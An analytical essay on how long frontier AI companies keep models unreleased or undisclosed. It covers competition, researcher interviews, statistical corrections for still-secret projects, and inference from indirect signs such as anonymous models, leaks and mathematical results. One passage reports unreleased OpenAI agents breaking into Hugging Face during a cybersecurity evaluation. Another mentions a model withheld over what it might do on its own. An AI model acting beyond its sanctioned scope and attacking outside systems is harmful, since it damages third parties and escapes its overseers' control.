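Buck estimates that he would be equally happy to take a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and learn what its employees learn, or to be told now everything he would otherwise find out over the next 2.5 months. This measures the value of inside knowledge, so it isn't a lower estimate of how long models stay undisclosed. When he asked staff at AI companies, their median answer was similar, although he would like somebody to survey them properly.

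This figure is smaller than the age of a typical secret for several reasons. An employee learns mainly about one company, while the crystal ball covers all of them. Buck already hears a lot from friends and rumours, so he would learn less from a job than someone without those contacts. He also weighs information by how useful it is for making AI go well, and he thinks information about how companies train models to behave safely is the most useful, followed by early news of a model's abilities.

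A hypothetical example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose five companies each make one important discovery a month and keep it secret for six months. At any time, each company has six secrets, which its employees know. A crystal ball showing the next *n* months would reveal *n* discoveries from each company, or 5*n* in total. Working at one company and having the crystal ball are equally informative when 5*n* = 6, so *n* is 1.2 months. Inside access is therefore worth only about five weeks of foresight, even though the disclosure lag is six months. With only two companies, it would be worth three months.

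Discoveries that never become public would raise *n*, because the employee learns about them but the crystal ball never shows them. Rumours would lower it. Converting Buck's 2.5 months into a disclosure lag requires knowing how many companies have secrets worth learning and how well they keep them.

Kokotajlo and Buck could therefore both be right, though they probably disagree about recent models. Buck doesn't think company staff now learn about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders do, because companies tend to release models soon after training and testing them. That fits the bottom of Kokotajlo's range but not really the top.

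Inside information can also be disappointing. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in ability. If so, anyone who assumed that all undisclosed results were advances would have overestimated progress.

### How rivals shorten the lag

The argument that competition forces early releases depends partly on how close the competitors are, and in February 2026 they were very close. Between 5 and 19 February, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. A company that held its best model back for six months under those conditions would have been selling a model clearly worse than its rivals' for most of that time.

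The companies also seemed to be moving at a similar pace in private. When the Mythos drafts leaked in March, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had finished pre-training a new model codenamed Spud. If Spud was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, at least 27 days passed between the end of pre-training and release. The gap may have been much longer, since the report came an unknown time after pre-training ended.

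Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, add to the pressure to release models sooner. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on average, according to Epoch AI. The average gap in ability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a company waits much longer than four months to sell a model, a nearly equal one could already be available for free.

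This is only an average, and individual comparisons are rough. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google DeepMind model from five months earlier, scored 153.5. But their uncertainty intervals overlap, at about 148 to 159 for Kimi and about 151 to 161 for Gemini, so it isn't certain which model is better.

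A more serious problem with using the four-month figure as a limit on secrecy is that it comes from a period in which the leading companies were releasing strong models that others could distil. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Buck and Anders think that open-weight developers have probably relied on it substantially, so their models are closer to the frontier than their own algorithms would have got them. If a company kept its best model entirely to itself, nobody could distil it, and open-weight developers would probably need longer than four months to catch up.

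Closed competitors are better evidence that a long secret lead would be hard to keep, because companies such as Google and OpenAI have the computing power and staff to build strong models without copying anyone. But their released models can't rule out a lead, because two companies with equal public scores might be testing unreleased models with quite different capabilities.

### Reasons to hold models back

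A company may have reason to withhold a dangerous model whether or not it is ahead of its competitors. Anthropic held back Mythos because outsiders might misuse it, while OpenAI was concerned about what GPT-6.1 might do on its own. When the concern is misuse, a developer can sometimes add filters and release the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A model that goes beyond its instructions may need more training, and nobody can be sure how long that will take or whether it will work.

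Competition limits safety delays too. If another company releases a model with the same hacking abilities, a company that withholds its own protects fewer people and loses customers. But the limit is loose, because both companies may wait if they have the same worry.

Fear of copying can create a capability gap in AI research even without a release lag. The filters on Fable 5 also respond to distillation attempts and to work on building frontier AI models, such as designing specialised chips or pre-training systems. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up developers who may lack adequate safeguards. Whatever the reason, customers can have the model on release day but be unable to use it at full strength to build a competitor. Anthropic's own researchers face no such commercial restriction.

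Kokotajlo expects much longer secrecy once a company approaches AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. According to AI Futures Project, the company's leaders would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and competitors racing harder if they found out. Secrets would also be easier to keep, because fewer people need to know what the latest AI system can do when AI systems do most of the research. Kokotajlo thinks only a few dozen people might be responsible for checking whether the latest system is trustworthy.

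He accepts that this might not work. If the best way to train an AGI turned out to be learning from millions of conversations with customers, its developer could hardly conceal it. A company would also need to pay for its chips, which is hard without showing investors or customers what they are paying for. The prediction depends on the company having a comfortable lead.

### What AI researchers expect

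In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 11 of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and asked whether those companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave clear answers, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six had more complicated views, and three of them thought it would depend on the company. By "internal", participants generally meant that the public couldn't buy access, which leaves open whether governments could get it.

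The study's abstract gives a higher figure, saying that 17 of 25 people expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use. The two counts can't measure exactly the same thing, since the ten who expected secrecy and the six with complicated views add up to only 16. The abstract's wording is broader, and someone could agree with it while expecting companies to release most of their models. Ten of 20 is the better figure for whether companies will keep research-capable models to themselves.

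The most common reason for expecting secrecy was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. Ten participants mentioned limited computing power. A chip answering customers' questions can't run the company's own experiments at the same time, and the experiments may be worth more. One former frontier-company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would otherwise cost $1 million in researchers' salaries.

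Money was also the main argument on the other side. Companies' need for revenue and investment came up in ten interviews. A startup founder argued that the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, so they have to show investors that revenue is growing. Seven participants thought the government might prevent a company from keeping such a system to itself, and one of them imagined an FBI raid. Three thought secrets would get out anyway, through spies, staff who change jobs or independent discovery.

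Companies may be able to earn revenue while keeping their best models secret. One PhD student in the study expected them to train a large model, keep it private, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. This would keep the best model from competitors and use fewer chips per customer. It would also make the release lag harder to see, because customers would keep getting new products at the usual rate. The founder's argument is good evidence that companies will keep selling models, but weaker evidence that they will sell their best ones.

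These opinions are about future systems, so they don't show how long companies hold models back now. The sample is also not representative. Field and colleagues chose participants partly through workshops and personal recommendations, and most of the 182 people they invited didn't take part. They also used an AI model, Claude, to sort the interviews into categories. But it matters that people with experience inside these companies took long-term internal use seriously, since they know the commercial pressures better than most outsiders.

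### Are the lags growing?

Release lags seemed to be shrinking until early 2026, and Buck expected that to continue for a while. Evidence since then suggests the opposite. Anthropic took 105 days to offer the public a Mythos-class model, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. In November, The Indian Express reported that another Anthropic model, whose training ended in July, was still unreleased, so its lag was at least 97 days.

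None of these delays is as long as GPT-4's, and they come from only two companies. Some of the increase could be temporary, if it reflects the safety concerns that followed a series of AI hacking incidents in 2026. Release lags at the leading companies have probably grown since 2025, but it is too early to call this a lasting trend. There is even less evidence on disclosure lags, partly because the table can't include models that nobody outside the companies has heard of.

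The cause of the recent increase in delays matters more for the future than the increase itself. A delay for safety reasons can end when the developer finishes its safeguards, but one that protects a lead may prolong itself. If the hidden model speeds up the company's research, the next model arrives sooner and the lead grows, so the company loses less by waiting and has less reason to publish. Competition has so far made it hard for any company to get into that position, but if one did, its rivals might not find out immediately.

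## Correcting the record for projects that are still secret

The average for known projects understates how long projects usually stay secret, because outsiders can count a project only after someone discloses it. If a developer finishes a project at time *s*, outsiders at time *t* can see it only if the delay between completion and disclosure is at most *t* − *s*. The record therefore omits projects that finished recently and will stay secret for years. Statisticians call this bias *right truncation*.

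Suppose half of all projects become public after two months and half after 14 months, so the true average delay is eight months. Ten projects finish in June 2026 and ten more in June 2027. At the end of 2027, an outsider knows about all ten from 2026 but only the five fast ones from 2027, and the average delay of these 15 projects is six months. If 40 projects had finished in June 2027, the outsider would know about 25 fast projects and five slow ones, and their average delay would be only four months.

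The bias therefore grows when the number of projects is rising. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2018) gives the mathematics for infections, which also applies to disclosures. If the number of cases grows exponentially at rate *r*, a delay of length *t* gets a weight proportional to e^(−*rt*) when researchers look backwards from the later event. If the number of projects doubles every year, a project disclosed after a year gets half the weight of one disclosed immediately, because half as many projects were finishing a year ago.

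The error can be large. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) examines 304 people who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. They had died an average of 7.1 days after their first symptoms. But many people who fell ill in late March and would later die were still alive on 5 April, so they weren't in the data. Correcting for this with one standard type of curve raised the estimated average to between 19 and 36 days, depending on the fitting method.

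Truncation distorts estimates of long delays more than estimates of the average. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (Overton, Stage and colleagues, 2020) estimated the time from infection to symptoms in 65 early COVID-19 cases. Correcting for truncation raised the average from 3.5 to 4.7 days, but it raised the estimated chance of a delay longer than 14 days more than tenfold, from 0.06% to 0.75%. The error in long delays matters more than the error in the average when judging whether a project could plausibly stay secret for two years.

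Models that outsiders know about but can't use are easier to handle. OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 has no release date, but its release lag is at least as long as the time since the company first had it. Statisticians call this *right censoring*, and standard methods can use a value like "at least 97 days". *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) warns that leaving such cases out has the same effect as truncation. An average release lag should therefore include unreleased models. This method doesn't work for disclosure lags, because outsiders can't enter a minimum delay for a model they have never heard of.

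### Estimating how many are hidden

*Nowcasting* means estimating how many events have already happened when some of them haven't been recorded yet. Insurers had an early need for it because customers report some accidents long after they happen, and insurers must set money aside before those reports arrive. Epidemiologists took up the method for AIDS and, according to *Nowcast-It*, a guide to nowcasting software, have since used it for Ebola and COVID-19.

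The basic correction is a single division. Let *F*(*d*) be the share of projects that become public within *d* months. Höhle and an der Heiden, in *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, give the formula, which for projects that finished *d* months ago is

estimated number finished = number disclosed so far / *F*(*d*).

If *F*(3) is 0.5 and outsiders know of four projects that finished three months ago, about eight finished and four are still hidden.

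This estimate is approximate. If every total was equally likely beforehand, there is roughly a 93% chance that the number of hidden projects is between one and eleven. The formula also fails when nobody has disclosed anything, since zero divided by any share is zero. An outsider who has heard of no projects from the past month would estimate that none had finished, and this is when the estimate is least believable. Höhle and an der Heiden avoid this with a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of plausible totals and updates it as reports arrive.

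### Where *F* comes from

The formula needs a value for *F*, but the known cases underrepresent long delays. *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) handles this by working backwards from the longest delay. The table below illustrates the method with invented numbers. In this example, developers finish a batch of projects every three months, and an outsider counts those that have become public by today.

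| Batch finished | Public within 3 months | After 3 to 6 months | After 6 to 9 months | After 9 to 12 months | Known today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months ago | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 months ago | 5 | 3 | 1 | Too early | 9 |
| 6 months ago | 4 | 2 | Too early | Too early | 6 |
| 3 months ago | 4 | Too early | Too early | Too early | 4 |

The obvious calculation is that 18 of the 29 known projects came out within three months, so *F*(3) is 62%. This is too high, because the newest batch can contribute only fast projects. The backward method compares batches only over delays that all of them have had time to show:

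1. Only the oldest batch can show delays of nine to 12 months. One of its ten known projects took that long and nine were faster, so *F*(9) is 0.9.
2. The two oldest batches have both had nine months. They contain 18 projects that came out in that time, and 15 of those took six months or less. *F*(6) is therefore 0.9 × 15/18, or 0.75.
3. The three oldest batches have all had six months. They contain 21 projects that came out in that time, 14 of them within three months. *F*(3) is therefore 0.75 × 14/21, or 0.5.

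The same rule works for a table of any size. Let *g*(*j*) be the share of projects with delays of up to *j* whose delays fall in the interval ending at *j*, counting only batches old enough to show delays that long. Then *F*(*d*) is the product of 1 − *g*(*j*) over all intervals after *d*.

Dividing the number of known projects in each batch by that batch's *F* gives ten, ten, eight and eight projects, or 36 in total. The outsider knows about 29, so seven are hidden, four of them in the newest batch. If we count each project's delay as the top of its range, the average delay rises from 4.7 months for the known projects to about 5.6 after the correction.

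### Delays longer than the record

The calculation assumed that every project comes out within 12 months. The table would look the same if some took longer, because those projects don't appear in any row. If only 80% of projects come out within a year, every value of *F* falls by a fifth. *F*(3) is then 0.4, and the four known projects in the newest batch imply that ten were finished, not eight. If only half come out within a year, the estimate rises to 16.

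Seaman and colleagues show that this is a general limit. Without further assumptions, researchers can use right-truncated data to estimate *F* only relative to its value at the longest delay they could have observed. They can fit a curve and extend it past that point, but the answer depends heavily on the curve. In the COVID-19 data, two types of curve looked fairly similar over the observable delays, but across all the team's fits, the estimated share of eventual deaths that came more than 30 days after the first symptoms ranged from 21% to 88%.

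They also warn that delays may form two separate groups, for example if doctors keep some very ill patients alive on ventilators for a long time. Delays in revealing secret technology could easily do the same, with commercial models coming out after months and classified work after decades. A curve could fit the commercial models perfectly and still miss the classified group.

### Projects that never come out

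Waiting longer helps with slow disclosures but not with projects that are never disclosed. Even a perfect estimate of *F* from disclosed cases describes only projects that eventually become public, so estimating the share that never do requires other evidence.

Public records can miss many events, as reports of self-driving car collisions show. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on media reports, with the collision reports that companies testing such cars in California must file within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the compulsory reports showed up to 22 collisions a month. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction produced no statistically significant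 match. Late reporting therefore can't explain most of the difference, and correcting for it would not have recovered the missing collisions. Many of them were probably too minor to make the news, so the comparison doesn't show that companies hide serious accidents.

The best evidence on deliberate secrets comes from a private collection of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* used this collection, which spans 2002 to 2016, to study the flaws and the tools for exploiting them. Federal Times reports that 40% of the flaws were still unknown to the public, while Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* puts the share at over half. On either count, a study of publicly known flaws would have missed a large part of the collection.

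The flaws' lifespans also varied widely. The average was 6.9 years, but according to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter of the exploits lasted a decade or longer and another quarter less than 18 months. RAND didn't name the source of the collection, and that source may not be typical even of organisations that hoard software flaws. A flaw is also much easier to keep secret than a large AI model, so these figures can't be applied to AI. They do show what an outsider could learn from one organisation's full list.

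An audit could provide such a list for technology projects. Suppose an auditor picks 40 projects at random from a company's internal records, all finished at least a year ago, and finds that ten had not become public within 12 months of finishing. Then 75% became public within a year, and *F*(3) in the earlier example falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The estimate from the four known projects rises to about 11 finished projects. Because the sample has only 40 projects, the range is about nine to 13, before allowing for the small number of projects in the original table. The auditor needs the full list, because a company that chooses which projects to show can make the hidden share look as small as it likes.

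Court records, archives and later admissions are weaker evidence but easier to get. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, but usually only those relevant to the dispute. Archives can cover a whole agency, but they often open decades later and describe the secrecy of an earlier generation. Officials may also have destroyed the papers, as they did with the designs for Colossus. A retired engineer's admission can raise the minimum count of hidden projects, but it can't show that no others remain.

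Another approach is to estimate how long people can keep a secret. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* predicts that someone involved would expose a conspiracy of a few thousand people within decades, deliberately or by accident, and one of hundreds of thousands in less than five years. A very large project is therefore unlikely to stay hidden forever, but a project the size of an AI company could stay secret for decades, and a small team's project for longer. These estimates also depend on how often people leak. Researchers who calculate that rate from exposed secrets will overestimate it, because their data leaves out the secrets that people kept.

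### Small samples and changing habits

The oldest batch in the table strongly affects the result because it is the only evidence about the longest delays. If its slowest project had stayed secret, *F*(3) would have been 0.56 instead of 0.5, and the estimate for the newest batch would have fallen from eight projects to about seven, so more secrecy would have made the outsider think that less was hidden. Seaman and colleagues advise ignoring delays so long that only a few cases could have shown them. In their COVID-19 data, they stopped at 31 days, a delay that at least 20 people could have shown. *F* then describes only delays up to that shorter limit.

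The AI record falls far short of that standard, with about half a dozen systems from three companies. Charniga and colleagues recommend separate estimates for groups that may have different delays, but splitting the AI systems by company would leave only a few in each group. Even with better data, the correction they recommend performed poorly in simulations that combined very rapid growth with long delays, and AI may well have both.

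Disclosure habits can also change while researchers are measuring them. On 23 May 2011, during a large *E. coli* outbreak in Germany, the authorities asked local health offices to report suspected cases of a dangerous complication immediately, without the usual quality checks, and reporting delays fell sharply. Höhle and an der Heiden later tested several methods against the complete record. For the most recent days, a method that ignored truncation did better than one that corrected for it but assumed constant delays, because ignoring truncation biases estimates towards short delays, which happened to match the faster reporting. A model that included the date of the change did best overall on one standard measure of accuracy. Using only cases from the previous 25 days also helped a little, but a shorter window leaves fewer cases to estimate from.

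AI companies have probably moved in the opposite direction since 2025, at least for release lags. If disclosure has slowed too, an *F* estimated from older models is too high, and the resulting estimate of hidden projects is too low. Suppose the true *F*(3) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Four known projects would then mean 16 had been finished, but an outsider using the old value would estimate eight.

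An outsider may not be able to detect a change in disclosure delays. If the number of newly disclosed projects halves, developers may have finished half as many, or they may be disclosing them more slowly. *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay*, which concerns HIV records in Europe, explains that researchers cannot estimate delays from the data alone if those delays can change over time without restriction. They have to assume something, such as a constant delay. For AI, they could look for a reason to expect a change, such as a new disclosure law or a company's decision to stop publishing.

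Even an accurate count of hidden projects wouldn't show how capable they are. The correction assumes that hidden projects resemble those that became public, but developers choose what to hide. Anthropic held back Mythos because it was unusually capable, so treating withheld models as average would understate the internal frontier. But developers also have little reason to publicise failures, so four hidden projects could include the best system in the world or could all have failed.

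## Inferring hidden progress from indirect signs

Outsiders trying to judge whether a company has a much better model than its public one look for indirect signs, such as large chip orders, a strong anonymous model on a public leaderboard, or a mathematical proof that seems beyond any product on sale. Most of these signs also have ordinary explanations, so it is hard to tell how much evidence each one provides.

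### Updating on a sign

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a sign is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 25% chance that a developer has an unreleased model much stronger than its public one, which is odds of 1 to 3. The outsider then sees a sign that would appear 40% of the time if the model existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the new odds are 4 to 3, or a probability of about 57%.

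The table starts from the same 25% and uses invented figures for three observations.

| Observation | Chance if the model exists | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An uncommon sign | 40% | 10% | 4 | 57% |
| A common sign | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| No uncommon sign | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 18% |

A sign that is very likely to appear if a hidden model exists is still weak evidence for that model if the sign usually appears anyway. When a sign fits a theory, it's easy to forget to ask how often it would appear if the theory were wrong.

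The hypothesis also has to specify how much stronger the unreleased model is than released ones. Leading developers nearly always have some unreleased model, so evidence that one exists adds little. The starting odds can come from past delays or from forecasts, but either can be badly off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, prediction markets had put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal level at the 2025 mathematical olympiad at under 20% before an unreleased OpenAI model did so, although the markets used slightly stricter criteria.

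### Spending, hiring and patents

Training a much larger model takes a lot of chips and electricity, and outsiders can find signs of both in suppliers' accounts, planning applications and satellite photographs. But a company also needs chips to serve its customers, so if its chip orders and sales both double, the orders are little evidence of hidden progress. New data centres also take a long time to build, so orders are better evidence about a company's next models than about the ones it has now.

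Spending is more useful for ruling out hidden progress than for detecting it. An organisation with no access to a large data centre probably hasn't trained a large general model in secret, however clever its staff are.

Hiring is harder to interpret. If an AI company suddenly recruits 20 virologists, it may have found that a new model can provide dangerous information about viruses. It may also be preparing for a new law, building a product for drug companies or acting on a forecast. Departures are ambiguous too. Many American physicists left their universities for secret work during the Second World War, but a large number worked on radar rather than the atomic bomb.

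The US government can impose a secrecy order on a patent application if publishing it might harm national security. About 6,000 of these orders were in force in the early 2020s. The government publishes the total but not the inventions, so a rise in the total doesn't show which technology is advancing. An order also shows only that an official considered an invention sensitive, not that it works. A lack of AI patents is even weaker evidence about progress, because a patent reveals a training method to competitors and a company may prefer to keep it as a trade secret.

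### Anonymous models, leaks and incidents

In late April 2024, an unannounced model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different AI models. Landymore reports in *Mystery Deepens as Super Powerful AI Appears, Then Disappears* that testers thought it was about as good as GPT-4 and possibly better. The site removed it within days, blaming unexpectedly high traffic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added to the speculation by posting that he had "a soft spot for gpt2".

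The programmer Simon Willison suspected that the anonymous model on the Arena was a preview from OpenAI, though an unknown developer could have made it. The site's operators confirmed that they had hosted new models for developers before. Willison was almost certainly right, because OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, 13 days after the model disappeared, and one of the company's researchers said that a version of GPT-4o had been on the Arena under a name nearly identical to the anonymous model's.

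The anonymous model gpt2-chatbot was not GPT-5. Its appearance on a public leaderboard was good evidence that a release was coming, but weak evidence of a large hidden lead. A developer usually has little reason to test a model on a public leaderboard unless it plans to release it soon, and a developer that wanted to hide its best system would not test it there.

Accidental leaks can be much better evidence, especially if the company confirms them, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But the leaked Mythos text was a draft announcement, so the leak made the model's existence more believable but didn't make Anthropic's description of it any more neutral.

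Incidents can also reveal an unreleased model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that unreleased models were responsible. A successful attack shows at least what the whole system can do, but the underlying model may not be far ahead of released ones. Many agents were working together, and developers often switch off safeguards for this kind of test, so a released model under the same conditions might have done some of the same things.

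### Results that released models haven't matched

A surprising result is evidence of a hidden model only if released models couldn't have produced it, and often nobody has tested whether they could. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. On 1 August, Willison (2026) quoted the company as crediting "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", at a cost of less than $2,000 per problem. He pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

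Astra was real, and OpenAI began releasing it 33 days later. But the capability gap between it and released models was smaller than the results suggested. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an observation that two released models, Sol and Fable, had since proved one of the results, the existence of "nonsofic groups". This may have been easier once the answer was known. Still, nobody could have known what the released models could do until someone tested them.

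#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, covering 372 families of related results, from a different unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls the model only an "internal frontier model". The company had announced on 8 September that the model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, so the model was at least 28 days old when the manuscripts came out. In September OpenAI had also claimed more than 100 solutions to open problems after less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

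Much of the collection still needs checking. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

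By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The error rate can't be inferred from the three withdrawals out of 722, because nobody has checked all the others with equal care.

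News reports also disagree about whether outsiders endorsed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted confirmed them. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group did not endorse the findings, though it said the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions. The second account is more precise, and it's safer to assume the group has not checked the proofs.

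Even if every proof is correct, it is hard to tell how far the model is ahead of released ones. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results that the company considered significant. If each family of results answers one problem, the published results cover roughly one problem in 11. Some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with them itself. Some of those questions may have been open only because nobody had worked on them.

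However, OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, so heavy use of computing power can't explain most of the collection. It also says that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. Meanwhile, researchers could give an already released model the same questions with the same amount of computing power and no internet access. That test would measure the gap much better than the number of manuscripts does.

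The Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence of a gap. OpenAI reportedly spent $15 million on it and ran 10,000 agents. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, claims OpenAI used the same route he and Levent Alpöge had been following with help from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing. If Buckmaster is right about the route, two experts using at least some commercially available tools were already close to the same result.

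#### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a much more famous result on 20 November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he told readers it would be far too long on paper for any human to check.

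The people who maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The hypothesis is stated correctly in Mathlib, where experts had already examined the wording.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same output.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement and not a similar but easier one.
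4. Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that two more runs of Lean's official checker were still unfinished on 22 November, though the same checker had already accepted each of the 175,187 modules separately. The mathematician Daniel Litt considers the proof extremely likely to be correct but says that no human understands it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance before it awards a prize.

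Much less is certain about the model. The communities certified the proof but not how Alpöge produced it, and their statement doesn't mention Claude. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, his announcement didn't give the version of Claude. Mills reports that it was an unreleased "research" version. Checking the Lean code can't confirm this, but it is plausible, since Scientific American reported at the time that an unreleased research version had written a paper on a related problem in August.

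Alpöge also contributed a lot. He steered the work towards a promising approach and spent about six weeks on it with Claude, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows what an expert and a strong model could do together. It makes a large lead at Anthropic more likely, because mathematicians elsewhere had access to strong released models and hadn't found a proof. But probably few of them had spent six weeks trying with a model's help, so the proof doesn't show how much of the success came from the unreleased version.

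The secret was short-lived. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that on the Sunday before he published, Alpöge messaged Anthropic's chief executive about an announcement, so the public heard at least five days after he believed he had a proof. In August, Anthropic had said that it didn't expect the methods Claude was then using to lead to a proof. An outsider who treated that forecast as a limit on what Anthropic could soon do would have been wrong within three months.

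### When silence is evidence

In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then serving in the air force, visited a university library to look for foreign reactions to his work on nuclear fission. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

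His inference was good because it was so unusual for the papers to stop. Physicists had published about 100 papers on fission in 1939, and the subject had since become more important. Their authors had also stopped publishing at around the same time. Some could have moved to radar, but that alone would not explain why almost nobody was left to publish on fission. With invented figures, if the papers had an 80% chance of disappearing with a secret project and a 10% chance without one, the likelihood ratio was 8, which would have raised a 25% probability of a secret project to about 73%.

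Flyorov could not infer from the missing fission papers how far the Americans had got. They had begun withholding papers in 1940, before their government committed to building a bomb, and their first reactor didn't run until December 1942. Moscow also had better evidence from its spies.

Silence from an AI company is usually less informative because it is normal. As of January 2025, the last model whose size OpenAI had officially disclosed was GPT-3, from 2020, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*. When OpenAI kept the size of its next model secret, outsiders learned almost nothing about its quality, because OpenAI would have done so whether the model was excellent or disappointing (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

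A break in a research group's publishing habits can be a sign of hidden progress. If a group that posts a paper every month stops for half a year while its members keep their jobs, it may have found something worth hiding, but it may also have a new manager who dislikes publishing or an idea that failed. The evidence is stronger if several groups stop publishing on one topic but continue on others, because a general ban on publishing would affect every topic.

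### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles much faster than the United States. There were real signs of Soviet progress. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and that October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a similar rocket. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

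The missile gap favored the United States. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians now usually put the number at four.

The analysts had good evidence that the Soviet Union could build an intercontinental missile, but much less evidence that it was building hundreds, since Sputnik would have flown whether or not it was. The first Soviet missile was huge and slow to fuel, so the leadership built only a few and waited for a better design. Outsiders can misread an AI company's chip orders in the same way, because a company that could train a much larger model may wait for a better method.

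Khrushchev's boasts may have been evidence against a large arsenal. A leader with few missiles has more reason to exaggerate than one who can display hundreds. If a boast is more probable when the arsenal is small, its likelihood ratio for a large arsenal is below 1, and it should lower the estimate of the arsenal's size.

Believers in the gap also explained the missing evidence by saying that American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the missiles could be somewhere else. That was reasonable after one flight, but each further flight that found nothing should have lowered the estimate a little. President Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because of these photographs. He couldn't explain why in public without revealing the flights, so voters knew about the boasts but not the photographs.

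### The hidden GPT-5

In January 2025, The Algorithmic Bridge proposed that OpenAI had already built GPT-5 and was keeping it for internal use. On this theory, OpenAI was using the model to distill smaller, cheaper ones because that was worth more than selling access to it. The author called the idea "pure speculation" and said he had no leaks or insider information.

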